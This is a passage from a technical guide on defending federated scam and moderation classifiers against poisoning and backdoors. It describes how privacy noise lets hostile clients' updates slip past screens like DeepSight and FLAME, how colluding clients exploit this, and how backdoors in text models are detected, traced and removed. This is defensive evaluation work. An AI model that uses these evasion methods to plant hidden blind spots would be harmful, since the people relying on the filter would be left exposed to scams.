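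The mismatch is greatest for banks that use record-level privacy. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each transaction may satisfy customers and regulators, but in the example with a 0.1% starting chance, it gives no protection against seven false records. A hostile bank could supply thousands, or ignore the procedure and send any update it wanted. When an operator cites differential privacy as a defence against poisoning, an evaluator should ask whether ε covers a record or a client, whether it counts all training rounds, how large δ is, and who adds the noise.

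## Check whether privacy noise hides poisoned updates

Privacy noise weakens a planted behaviour, but it also obscures the differences a screen uses to tell hostile clients' updates from honest ones. A screen that works well in tests without noise may catch very little in a federation that adds it. This loss depends largely on whether clients add the noise before the server inspects their updates or the server adds it afterwards.

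### One score with and without noise

Suppose a screen gives every update a single score. Honest scores average 0 and poisoned scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A server that flags every score above the midpoint of 1.5 is wrong about 7% of the time. If each client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 before sending, the total standard deviation becomes √(1² + 5²) = 5.1. The averages are still 3 apart, but the same threshold now gives the wrong answer about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

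Adjusting the screen's threshold does not make up for the privacy noise. If the server accepts false alarms on 5% of honest updates, the screen catches 91% of poisoned updates without the noise and 15% with it.

The noise affects the shared model much less, because averaging cancels most of it. With 1,000 clients, the spread of the average score is 5.1/√1,000, or 0.16. If a fifth of the clients are hostile, the average moves by 0.6, almost four times that spread. The planted change then reaches the model even though the server cannot tell who sent it. If only one client in 1,000 is hostile, the average moves by 0.003, too small a shift to stand out from the noise in the model, at least in a single round.

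A server can also average each client's scores over many rounds. If a client takes part in 25 rounds and adds fresh noise in each, the noise in its average score shrinks from 5 to 1. This is feasible when the clients are banks, but phones rarely take part often enough.

Noise affects comparisons of whole updates in the same way. Two clients with identical updates of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum. If each client adds noise with a spread of 0.1 to a million parameters, the noise alone has a length of about 100, and the similarity falls to about 0.0001. That is too small to detect, because the similarity between unrelated noisy updates typically differs from zero by about 0.001 by chance.

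### Six screens tested on noisy updates

Naseri and colleagues found that backdoors work better when hostile clients skip the local noise that honest clients add. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing screens could detect these clients: DeepSight, FLAME, FLShield, Multi-Krum, MESAS (which combines six statistical measures) and FreqFed (which converts updates into frequencies and groups them). The server drew 30 of 120 clients in each round, and six of the 30 were hostile. Honest clients added record-level noise during training.

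In the first test, on evenly divided handwritten digits with ε = 1, skipping the noise gave the attacker a success rate near 100% with no screen. Adding the noise greatly weakened the backdoor, but the screens then barely reduced its success further, because they removed honest and hostile updates almost indiscriminately.

Comparing pairs of updates showed why. Without privacy noise, the hostile updates lay close together and pointed in similar directions. When every client added noise, all pairs had a similarity close to zero, and the distances between hostile updates overlapped with those between other updates. When only the honest clients added noise, the hostile updates still formed an unusually tight group.

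The next table shows results for digit data split unevenly among clients, with ε = 5. Each "kept" cell gives the share of hostile updates kept, followed by the share of honest updates kept.

| Screen | Kept, hostile clients skip noise | Attack success | Kept, hostile clients add noise | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | – | 97% |
| DeepSight | 4%, 100% | 11% | 100%, 100% | 96% |
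| FLAME | 2%, 70% | 11% | 37%, 59% | 69% |
| MESAS | 89%, 95% | 100% | 88%, 78% | 80% |
| FLShield | 45%, 44% | 92% | 37%, 40% | 82% |
| Multi-Krum | 98%, 42% | 100% | 36%, 57% | 77% |
| FreqFed | 98%, 42% | 100% | 7%, 69% | 12% |

The masking effect is clearest with DeepSight, which removed nearly all the hostile updates without noise and none of those with it. FLAME lost much, but not all, of its ability to separate hostile updates from benign ones.

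Multi-Krum and FreqFed did the opposite and kept almost every hostile update that had no noise, but fewer of those that did. For Multi-Krum, this is probably because the distance between two noisy updates includes noise from both clients, so an update without noise is closer to all the others. Multi-Krum selects updates with close neighbours, so it favoured the clients that broke the rules by leaving out the noise. Hostile clients sent 20% of the updates but about 37% of those that Multi-Krum kept.

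An operator can guard against that failure by checking each update's length. In the example with a million parameters, the required noise has a length of 100, give or take about 0.1, so an update of length 1 lacks it. The server has to know how much noise each client should have added, which depends on the client's batch size and number of training steps. The check catches only clients that skip the noise, since a poisoned update with the required noise has the right length.

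### How the result changes with noise, attackers and data

Weaker noise made hostile updates easier to find again. The following figures for the digits, with hostile clients adding the required noise, again list hostile updates kept, then honest ones.

| ε | DeepSight | FLAME | Multi-Krum | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 100% | 41%, 56% | 41%, 56% | 42%, 56% |
| 5 | 100%, 100% | 37%, 59% | 36%, 57% | 7%, 69% |
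| 10 | 99%, 95% | 10%, 76% | 23%, 60% | 6%, 77% |

With ε = 10, FLAME held the attack's success rate to 13%, but the rate still reached 97% with DeepSight. An operator cannot simply raise ε until the defense works, because a higher ε gives users less privacy.

Screening also lowers accuracy substantially when the noise is strong. With ε = 1 and hostile clients adding the noise, the model was 79% accurate without a screen, 65% with Multi-Krum and 55% with FLAME. One reason is that discarding updates leaves fewer to average, so less of the noise cancels out. Multi-Krum kept about 16 of the 30 updates, which makes the noise in the average about 37% larger.

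The contrast between DeepSight's 4% and 100% depends on having six hostile clients per round. With only two and no noise, DeepSight kept 73% of the hostile updates, and the backdoor worked 68% of the time. When those two clients added noise, DeepSight kept all their updates, but the backdoor worked only 30% of the time. With so few attackers, the noise hurt the attack by weakening the backdoor more than it helped by hiding the updates.

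Privacy noise did not visibly hide hostile updates on the one text task, which was classifying tweets as positive or negative. With six hostile clients and ε = 5, DeepSight kept every update and FLAME kept 1% of the hostile ones, whether or not the hostile clients had added noise. However, the models classified only 55% to 65% of the tweets correctly, so the result is weak evidence about a usable moderation tool. The low accuracy also makes the attack success rates hard to interpret. Even when FLAME removed 99% of the hostile updates, the attack "succeeded" 42% to 48% of the time, roughly as often as a model that was almost guessing might be wrong without any attack.

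Colluding clients can exploit the masking. In Li and colleagues' tests on four datasets, their average success rate against the six screens was 90.3%. Hostile clients that only added the required noise averaged 57.5%, and those that added none averaged 51.9%.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Li and colleagues considered several ways to stop colluding clients, and all of them had serious drawbacks.

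- Discarding a random share of the updates lowered the attack's success slightly and ordinary accuracy by more.
- A strict deadline might exclude colluding clients, because coordination takes time. The proposed limit was about six seconds, but the researchers estimated that an honest client would need 5.9. Ordinary differences between phones or network connections would be far larger than that margin.
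- Noise added by the server on top of the clients' own reduced the attack's success on digits from 99.9% to 42.5%. It also reduced accuracy from 88% to 11%, no better than guessing among ten digits.
- A tighter limit on gradients, which also reduces the noise, held the attack below 20% with Multi-Krum, FLAME or FreqFed. Accuracy fell from about 91% to between 59% and 67%.

The tests favoured the attacker by making six of the 30 clients hostile. That 20% share is far above Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits for phones. When 5% of the clients were hostile and the server sampled clients at random, the colluding clients' success rate on digits ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the screen. In a federation of 20 institutions, even 5% would be only one member, so collusion would be impossible.

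The datasets were also small, and some of the models were inaccurate. With ε = 20, the ten-class photo classifier was right only about a third of the time, even without a screen. In all the main tests, clients added record-level noise themselves, so the results do not apply to a server that inspects updates before adding noise.

### Sabotage under local noise

Noise added by clients also weakens the defences against general damage. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested three training methods with images divided almost evenly among 20 clients. In two, clients add noise to their gradients during training. In the third, LDP-FL, a client randomly replaces each parameter with one of two permitted values.

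When the server used plain averaging, two hostile clients could ruin the model even if they followed the privacy procedure, because local noise restricts how a client sends its update but does not ensure that the client trains honestly. On digits, they raised the error rate from 5% to at least 85% with the first method and from 11% to at least 64% with LDP-FL.

Robust rules helped against attackers who had not prepared for them. On pictures of clothing, three hostile clients using the first method raised the error rate under Multi-Krum from 22% to at most 31%. An attacker who could see every honest update and designed false ones accordingly did much more damage. With the two gradient-noise methods, the error rate under Multi-Krum passed 60% when 15% of the clients were hostile and approached 80% when 20% were. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate on digits reached 90% when 15% of the clients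 were hostile.

Attacks did more damage when privacy was stronger. At ε = 0.75, one or two hostile clients out of 20 severely damaged the gradient-noise methods, despite the robust rules. This may be partly because a very noisy model is already close to failure. In one setting, LDP-FL trained normally at ε = 0.674 and collapsed at 0.673. Such a sharp boundary may be specific to that setting, but it suggests that a model this noisy can tolerate little extra disturbance.

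When the data was uneven, two hostile clients could stop the gradient-noise methods from producing a useful model under Multi-Krum. The trimmed mean sometimes performed better with very uneven data, so an operator cannot assume that the best rule for evenly divided data is also the best for uneven data.

Wang and colleagues measured overall error and did not try to plant a blind spot. They do point out that sabotage is harder to recover from when training is private, because every round uses up some of the clients' privacy allowance. If the model fails, the operator cannot simply ask the same clients to start again.

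### Why robust rules and noise conflict

Rules such as Krum and the median rely on honest updates agreeing with one another, and independent noise makes them disagree. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, expressed the conflict as a condition. A robust rule's standard guarantee holds if

√(V + 8d · Gₘₐₓ² · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) ≤ k · ‖g‖

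Here g is the true gradient, the direction in which honest training should move the model. V is the variance of honest gradients before noise is added, and the rest of the sum under the root is the variance of the noise. The model has d parameters, each client computes its gradient from a batch of b records, and Gₘₐₓ is the maximum gradient length. The privacy parameters ε and δ apply to a single training step. The constant k depends on the rule and gets smaller as the share of hostile clients grows.

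The noise term grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the square of the batch size. For a fixed share of hostile participants, the batch size must therefore grow roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that a common image model with 25.6 million parameters would need batches of more than 5,000 examples. By the same rough rule, FedMod, with 172 million parameters, would need batches of about 13,000. A Mastodon moderator in that study labelled only 128 posts.

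They tested the theory on a phishing detector with just 69 parameters. Five of the 11 clients were hostile, and the server used minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the group of updates that lie closest together. Batches of 10 records were enough for training without privacy noise or an attack. Batches of 50 were enough with either one, but training with both required batches of 500.

The formula gives a similar result. For this rule, with n clients of which f are hostile, k = (n − f)/(√8 · f), which is 0.42 here. With δ = 0.000001, ε = 1 and the true gradient at its maximum length, the noise alone is 1.76 times as long as the gradient for batches of 50 and 0.18 times as long for batches of 500, so only the larger batch can meet the condition.

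A rule that fails the condition may still work, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Guerraoui and colleagues call the relationship an antagonism, not a strict impossibility. Their follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), still found that this theory is inherently incompatible with the usual kind of privacy noise.

Later work gives a more favourable answer. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that when clients must hide their data from the server, the training error is at least of the order

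d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where each of n clients holds m examples, f clients are hostile and G measures how uneven the data is. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of hostile clients alone. The middle term is the extra cost of dealing with both, and it is f/d times the first. In a model with 100,000 parameters and four hostile clients, it adds only 0.004% to the cost of privacy.

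Allouah and colleagues designed an aggregation rule that comes close to this limit for simple models. Their proven limits for the median are worse by a factor of d in the middle term, which would make the extra error in the example about four times the error from privacy alone. The choice of rule therefore matters a great deal once clients add noise. These results cover the error over all the training data, not narrow blind spots.

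They also cite earlier proofs that privacy and robustness reinforce each other when the server is trusted with the clients' data. In that case, nobody has to add noise to the individual updates before the server compares them.

### Designs that combine noise with robustness

Zhu and Ling (2022), in *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation*, avoid the problem by limiting what each client sends. In their method, DP-RSA, a client sends only +1 or −1 for each parameter, indicating whether the shared model's value is above or below the client's own. For privacy, the client reverses each sign with some probability. A hostile client can choose any signs but cannot send larger values than other clients, so the server does not have to find outliers among noisy values. In the error bound, the effects of noise and hostile clients add instead of multiplying.

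If a client keeps each sign with probability γ, the stated privacy is ε = ln(γ/(1 − γ)). Reversing 20% of the signs gives ε = 1.39, and reversing 45% gives ε = 0.2. These figures overstate the protection, because the proof compares only the two possible values of a single sign in a single round. If a change in a client's data alters 1,000 signs, the privacy loss can be 1,000 times as large, and it grows with every round.

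With three hostile clients out of 30 on digits and two out of 20 on photographs, DP-RSA performed almost as well as it did without noise. The tests covered only general sabotage. If hostile clients all pushed the model towards the same blind spot, each would have as much influence as an honest client, and the server would have no sign that they were hostile.

Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, designed their method for institutions that want record-level privacy. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, which evens out random variation and exposes small hostile pushes that persist from round to round. The server then limits how far each running average may lie from the previous combined one:

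mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (1/n) · Σ Clip(mₜ,ᵢ − mₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ,ᵢ is the running average from client i, mₜ is the combined one, and Clip shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed length. The server adds noise only after this step, so the noise does not interfere with the comparison. The server also adds less noise than the clients would. If 20 clients each added enough noise to hide a record on their own, the sum would contain √20, or about 4.5, times as much noise as the server adds.

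This version requires a trusted server. In DP-BREM+, the clients use secure aggregation with checks on their hidden inputs and generate the noise jointly. Gu and colleagues report better accuracy and stronger protection than earlier combinations in experiments on digits, photographs and handwritten characters. They aimed to stop attacks that prevent the model from learning at all, so an operator would have to test separately for blind spots.

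Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) propose a compromise called CAFCOR in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. Each pair of honest clients shares secret noise that cancels in the sum, and every client adds a smaller amount of its own noise that does not cancel. The server sees noisy individual updates and gives less weight to those that increase the spread of the updates in an unusual direction. The researchers prove that accuracy can approach that of a trusted server when few clients are hostile, but acknowledge that the added noise can hide honest contributions and make filtering harder. Each pair of clients needs a shared secret, which means 190 secrets for 20 institutions and about 500 billion for a million phones.

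### Why screening before the noise affects the privacy guarantee

Screening updates before adding noise prevents the noise from hiding poisoned ones, but the server must then add the right amount of noise. That amount depends on how much one person's or one client's data could change the result, including by changing which updates the screen removes.

Gu and colleagues illustrate this with the values 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. If one value changes by at most 1, the average changes by at most 0.2, but the median can change by 1, so it needs five times as much noise for the same ε. With more values, the average becomes less sensitive, but the median in this example does not.

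A screen that accepts or rejects whole updates can be even more sensitive. Suppose the server clips updates to length 1 and one record can change a client's update by at most 0.01. Without a screen, noise scaled to 0.01 is enough for record-level privacy. If changing that record could change whether the screen accepts the update, the sum could change by as much as 1, and the server would need 100 times as much noise.

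Client-level privacy has a similar problem when the screen compares clients with one another. Adding one client might change which group FLAME classifies as the majority, and the server would then drop several other clients. The usual calculation of ε assumes that one client changes the sum by at most the clipping limit. An operator who uses that calculation after such a screen may report an ε that is too small.

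Two kinds of screen limit the effect. A server can judge each update only against a fixed public reference, so that one client's data does not affect how it treats another's update. It can also shorten suspicious updates instead of rejecting them, as DP-BREM does, so that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the result.

The noise protects the released model but not the screening records. Those records are based on updates without noise, so if the coordinator tells other members which banks it flagged, the privacy guarantee doesn't cover that disclosure unless the privacy calculation includes it.

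### Where to add the noise

| Where the noise enters | What the server can inspect | What it can still detect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the client, before sending | Noisy individual updates | Very large updates, missing noise, and persistent deviations by clients that return often | Ordinary-sized poisoned updates can blend in |
| At the server, after screening | Clean individual updates | Whatever the screen finds without noise | Clients must trust the server or a secure enclave, and the screen can increase the noise required |
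| In the sum, under secure aggregation | Only the noisy sum | Oversized updates, if clients prove their length, and effects on the combined model | No individual update is available for screening |

For a large federation of phones, noise in the sum is the best fit. The operator has already given up screening updates to protect users, so masking them sacrifices no further screening. Each phone can add a small share of the noise. For 1,000 phones to produce a total spread of 1.8 times the clipping limit, each needs to add only 0.057 times the limit. If a tenth of the phones leave out their share, the total spread falls by about 5%, so the operator should ask for slightly more than the minimum. These small shares also conceal a poisoned update far less than full local noise would, although secure aggregation hides the update anyway.

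Institutions benefit more from adding noise after screening. A group of about 20 members could run both steps inside an enclave. With three banks, the coordinator should test each contribution on confirmed fraud cases before adding noise. That noise should be record-level, which protects the customers, because client-level noise is impractical for so few members.

If clients must add the noise themselves, the operator should repeat the screen's tests at the ε it intends to use. It should measure the share of hostile and honest updates that the screen keeps, with separate figures for hostile clients that add the noise and those that skip it. If the screen keeps hostile and honest updates at the same rate, it discards data without reducing the proportion of hostile updates.

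## Test the trained model and prepare for a poisoned one

A blind spot can survive all the defences used during training, so the operator has to look for it in the finished model and plan in case users find it first. Most of these checks need only the combined model, so they also work with secure aggregation.

### Miss rates by slice

Testing by slice means measuring the miss rate separately for each type of scam, language, group of intended victims and period. If the model misses all 50 messages from one campaign among 10,000 scams, overall recall barely changes, but the miss rate for that campaign as a separate slice is 100%.

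The test messages should come from outside the federation, because a client that mislabels a campaign in training would probably mislabel it in the test set too. Possible sources are police files, consumer hotlines and decoy phone numbers. For the Korean voice-phishing model, the institute could use frauds confirmed at companies that query the model but did not help train it.

Suppose the detector catches all 300 messages drawn at random from one slice. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The upper limit on the true miss rate is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. For n messages and no misses, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

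| Messages tested, none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes independent tests, and 300 near-copies of one message are closer to one test than to 300. The sample can also miss a smaller blind spot within a slice. If one campaign makes up 0.5% of parcel-delivery scams, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of its messages. The result provides no evidence about slices that nobody tested.

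Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten scam types, five languages, four victim groups and four quarters of the year give 800 combinations, which would need 240,000 labelled messages at 300 per combination. Testing each category separately requires 23 slices and at most 6,900 messages. The operator can then add the combinations where a missed scam would do the most harm or where honest clients have the fewest examples.

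Some slices will look bad by chance. If the operator tests 100 slices and investigates any result that would occur only one time in 20 without a fault, they will investigate about five slices that have no fault. Repeating the test on fresh messages removes most of these false alarms.

### Why a backdoor can pass these tests

Liu and Zou (2026) point out in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* that a poisoned text classifier can appear fully functional if the trigger never occurs in the validation data. If one scam in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 scams has only a 1% chance of including it. Adding more messages of the same kind hardly helps. Slice tests work best on blind spots whose subject the tester can guess, such as a known type of fraud.

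### Searching the model for a backdoor

The largest public effort to find hidden triggers was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast but works best on small models for which the tester has reference models, and much less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

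PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method for text, searches for words that push the model towards a wrong label when inserted into ordinary sentences. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text models, about half with backdoors, it achieved an AUC of about 0.9. At that AUC, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would catch only about 57% of backdoored ones, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

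A backdoor test's false-alarm rate can depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight-based test that flagged every backdoor in the study, but also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. An adjusted version of the test is meant to correct this. An operator of a federated classifier should therefore calibrate any such test on clean models trained by the same federated procedure as the classifier.

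The kind of trigger also matters. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) notes that most defences against backdoors target image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) adds that researchers tested earlier detection methods on models they had built themselves. Its own test models include two whose trigger is a subject or a named person instead of a fixed string, which is closer to a backdoor that makes a classifier miss one scam campaign. A small share of poisoned examples can also create a working backdoor whose trace is too faint for detectors to find, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025).

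Even a correct detection does not prove that someone attacked the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans, exploitable shortcuts learned from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. A scam filter might learn from honest examples that messages naming a certain courier are harmless. The operator would have to fix that fault even if nobody had planted it.

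### Removing a backdoor

Removing a backdoor is easier when the defender has recovered its trigger. DBS, another TrojAI method, used recovered triggers to cut a backdoor's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Other methods do not require knowing the trigger. SEAM retrains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it loses both its normal ability and the backdoor, then restores the normal ability with a small, correctly labelled set. *BackFlush* (2026) reports reducing attack success rates in language models from 95–99% to below 1%. The triggers in that test were typos, repeated words, phrases and patterns, so the result may not extend to a blind spot defined by subject matter.

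TrojAI scored repairs of classifiers by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (relative fall in attack success) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

With the DBS figures, the relative fall is (98.7 − 5.8)/98.7, or 94%. If the repair also lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%, fidelity would be 0.94 × 0.947 = 0.89. Fidelity uses overall accuracy, so a repair that ruined detection in a rare language could still score well. Some of the backdoor may also remain, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. An operator should therefore repeat the slice tests after any repair.

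### Checking messages as they arrive

A defender can also look for signs of a backdoor in individual decisions. For language models that give a short reason with each label, Liu and Zou measure how much of the reason is grounded in the words of the message, because a backdoor often changes the label without a matching explanation. The defender sets the detection threshold with 256 clean examples and does not need to know the trigger.

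On a dataset of toxic comments, the backdoors worked at least 98.7% of the time without the check and 1.3% to 1.9% of the time with it. The check wrongly flagged 2.5% to 3.7% of clean comments. ONION, an older method that looks for out-of-place words, let at least 80% of the attacks through in several of the same tests.

The results were much worse when the attacker had also trained the model to give plausible explanations. In a test on news articles, 46% to 63% of attacks passed a more elaborate version of the check, even when it was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%. Liu and Zou therefore recommend the check for sending suspicious cases to human reviewers, not for blocking messages automatically. At a million messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean 30,000 reviews. The check does not work for classifiers that return only a label.

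### Monitoring after release

Releasing a model in stages limits the harm from a blind spot that testing missed. Suppose an operator with ten million users first gives the model to 1% of them. A campaign that reaches one user in 1,000 would reach about 100 people in this group, and if 5% of them report it, the operator receives five reports. A campaign that reaches one user in 100,000 would probably produce none. An attacker can also wait for the full release before starting a campaign.

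Comparing the model with an independently trained detector can reveal a blind spot without relying on user reports. If both normally miss 10% of scams and their errors are unrelated, the model should pass about 20 of every 200 scams, and the detector should flag about 18 of those 20. If all 200 belong to a campaign in the model's blind spot, the model passes all of them and the detector flags about 180. The Korean banks' own detectors could be used for this if they learn from different labels. For private messages, a phone can run both the model and the detector and send only the number of disagreements.

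The operator should track these disagreements, along with user reports, by campaign and model version. A sudden drop in detection of one campaign just after a new version appears is more informative than a slow decline across all scams.

User reports help with monitoring but can also poison the next model. NIST's taxonomy describes how attackers caused VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar samples related to it. Like the attacks on Gmail's filter, this one relied on continuous updating. An operator can act on a report immediately but wait to train on it until someone has checked a sample of similar reports.

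### A changed scam or a changed model

The most likely reason for a sudden rise in misses is new wording in the scam messages, so the operator should check for that first. This means running the current and previous versions of the model on old and new messages from the same campaign. If both versions catch the old messages and miss the new ones, the scam has probably changed, but if only the current version misses the old messages, the model has changed.

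The new messages are worth testing on the previous version of the classifier even when the current version still catches the old messages. If only the previous version catches the new messages, they may contain a backdoor's trigger. But an aggregation rule that discards a minority's updates, a change in labelling or ordinary forgetting could produce the same result.

The comparison can also miss a planted fault. A slow attack may have already affected the previous version, so that both versions miss the new messages and the scam seems to have changed. Keeping older versions helps, but a version from before the attack may fail because it was never trained on that kind of scam. Investigators then need evidence about the clients' updates as well as the model's errors.

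### Tracing the hostile clients

Jia and colleagues developed FLForensics to find the clients responsible for a reported misclassification. It starts from a known error, unlike screening during training.

1. During training, the server saves the shared model and each participating client's update at regular intervals, by default every tenth round.
2. After release, somebody reports a misclassified input x, such as a scam that the model labelled y, "harmless".
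3. The server calculates how far each client's saved updates moved the model towards that answer.
4. It repeats the calculation with an unrelated input, which can be random text, also labelled y.
5. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores and accuses the groups that pushed the model towards the wrong answer on x much more than on the unrelated input.

The score for client k is

sₖ = −Σ αₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δₖ,ₜ

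The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part. wₜ is the shared model in round t, Δₖ,ₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how changing each parameter would affect the model's error if y were the right answer. A positive score means the client's updates made the answer y more likely.

The unrelated input helps avoid flagging honest clients whose messages are mostly harmless, because they score high on both inputs. Suppose 20 hostile clients average 8 on the reported scam and 1 on the unrelated text, while 20 of these honest clients average 6 on both. The ratio of the second score to the first is 0.125 for the hostile group and 1 for the honest group. The threshold is the ratio for both groups together, (1 + 6)/(8 + 6) = 0.5, so the method flags only the hostile group, whose ratio is below it.

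This threshold is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group always falls at or below it. Whenever a group has positive scores, the method therefore flags at least one client, even if nobody attacked. In one test where the backdoor did not work, it flagged ten honest clients and none of the 20 hostile ones.

Jia and colleagues therefore suggest checking first whether the error was planted. If the two average scores are within a factor of five of each other in every suspected group, the server treats the error as ordinary. This check correctly identified 96% of 50 planted errors and 98% of 50 ordinary ones. But if only one missed scam in 100 is due to poisoning, about two thirds of the errors the check labels as planted will be ordinary.

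### Accuracy, storage and privacy

In tests with three attacks on four image datasets and one set of tweets, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly. It flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients as hostile and missed at most 12.5% of hostile ones. On the tweets, it found all 20 hostile clients and misclassified up to three of the 80 honest ones. Attackers who poisoned fewer rounds were sometimes harder to trace, but their backdoors then worked much less often.

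Jia and colleagues' tests resemble training across institutions more than training across phones. They used 40 or 100 clients, of which 10% to 40% were hostile, and every client normally took part in every round. They left out smaller hostile shares because they considered such attacks ineffective, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack with oversized updates worked with far fewer hostile clients. If the server saves every tenth round, a phone that takes part only once has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the saved rounds. With only three banks, there are too few clients to form groups.

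Saving more rounds improves accuracy but takes more storage. On photographs, ten saved rounds were enough to classify 97% of clients correctly, and 50 were enough to classify all of them. The default settings required 3 to 22 gigabytes for the small models in the study. For a model with 172 million parameters, like FedMod's, one update takes about 0.69 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Saving 50 rounds would take about 0.7 terabytes with 20 institutions, or 34 terabytes if 1,000 phones took part in each round.

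FLForensics also conflicts with secure aggregation, because it needs each client's update and secure aggregation lets the server see only their sum. Jia and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, but they acknowledge that someone who broke into the server after training could steal the saved updates.

Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise in SMTFL, their system for checking clients in groups of three. It stores each client's updates encrypted and splits the key among the clients, so the server can read a suspect's updates only if a majority agrees. This could work for about 20 institutions that have agreed in advance when to open the records, but not for a million phones.

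### Rolling back and retraining

Once the operator confirms a dangerous blind spot, the first task is to block the messages the classifier misses, for instance with a temporary rule against the campaign's web addresses. The operator can then restore an earlier version of the model. This requires saved copies of the model but not individual clients' updates, so it also works with secure aggregation.

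The operator should choose a version by running every saved one on the missed messages and repeating the slice tests on the best candidates. The latest version that catches the campaign may still be poisoned, since a backdoor's success can vary from round to round. An older version may also miss scams that appeared after its release. If the hostile clients remain in the federation, they can plant the blind spot again.

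Retraining without the identified clients is more thorough. When FLForensics had missed two of 20 hostile clients, retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%. But retraining takes time, and many of the original phones may no longer be available.

Federated unlearning tries to remove a client's influence without retraining the model from scratch. The server adjusts the model to resemble one trained without that client's data. Zhao and colleagues report that their system restored accuracy almost to its level before the attack. They measured overall accuracy, so the operator must still test the affected slice of inputs.

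### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy treats tracing as a further defence for when others fail. It recommends protecting training data with access controls and records of its origin. It warns that clipping and differential privacy usually reduce accuracy and do not fully prevent altered updates from poisoning a model. Reese and colleagues similarly advise organisations to combine checks on data and models with filtering, independent testing and continuous monitoring.

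NIST is still preparing more practical guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, a draft outline from January 2026, matches attacks in the taxonomy to established security controls. The controls under consideration include change control, event logging, continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures. Its two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to a federated safety classifier.

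NIST planned to publish a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the outline for this kind of model. The page's new name follows a September executive order and does not change the earlier documents.

### Assessment record

An evaluator can fill in the following record for each version before release and update it after any incident. "Not known" is a valid entry, but it should count against release when the missing information concerns a serious risk.

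| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Model | Version, date, number of training rounds and person responsible |
| Clients | Who may join, identity checks and largest plausible hostile share |
| Labels | Who supplies them and who checks them |
| Updates | Aggregation rule, length limit, client weights and what the server can see |
| Screening | Share of updates kept for each language and type of client |
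| Differential privacy | ε, δ, whether they cover a record or a client, and who adds the noise |
| Slice tests | Source and number of messages, misses and highest miss rate not ruled out, for each slice |
| Untested slices | Each known gap and the harm a miss could cause |
| Backdoor search | Method, kinds of trigger covered and false alarms on comparable clean models |
| Monitoring | Independent detector, reporting channel, alarm threshold and person who responds |
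| Recovery | Saved versions, date of the last rollback test and means of tracing or removing a client |
| Decision | Full release, limited release or no release, with reasons and a review date |
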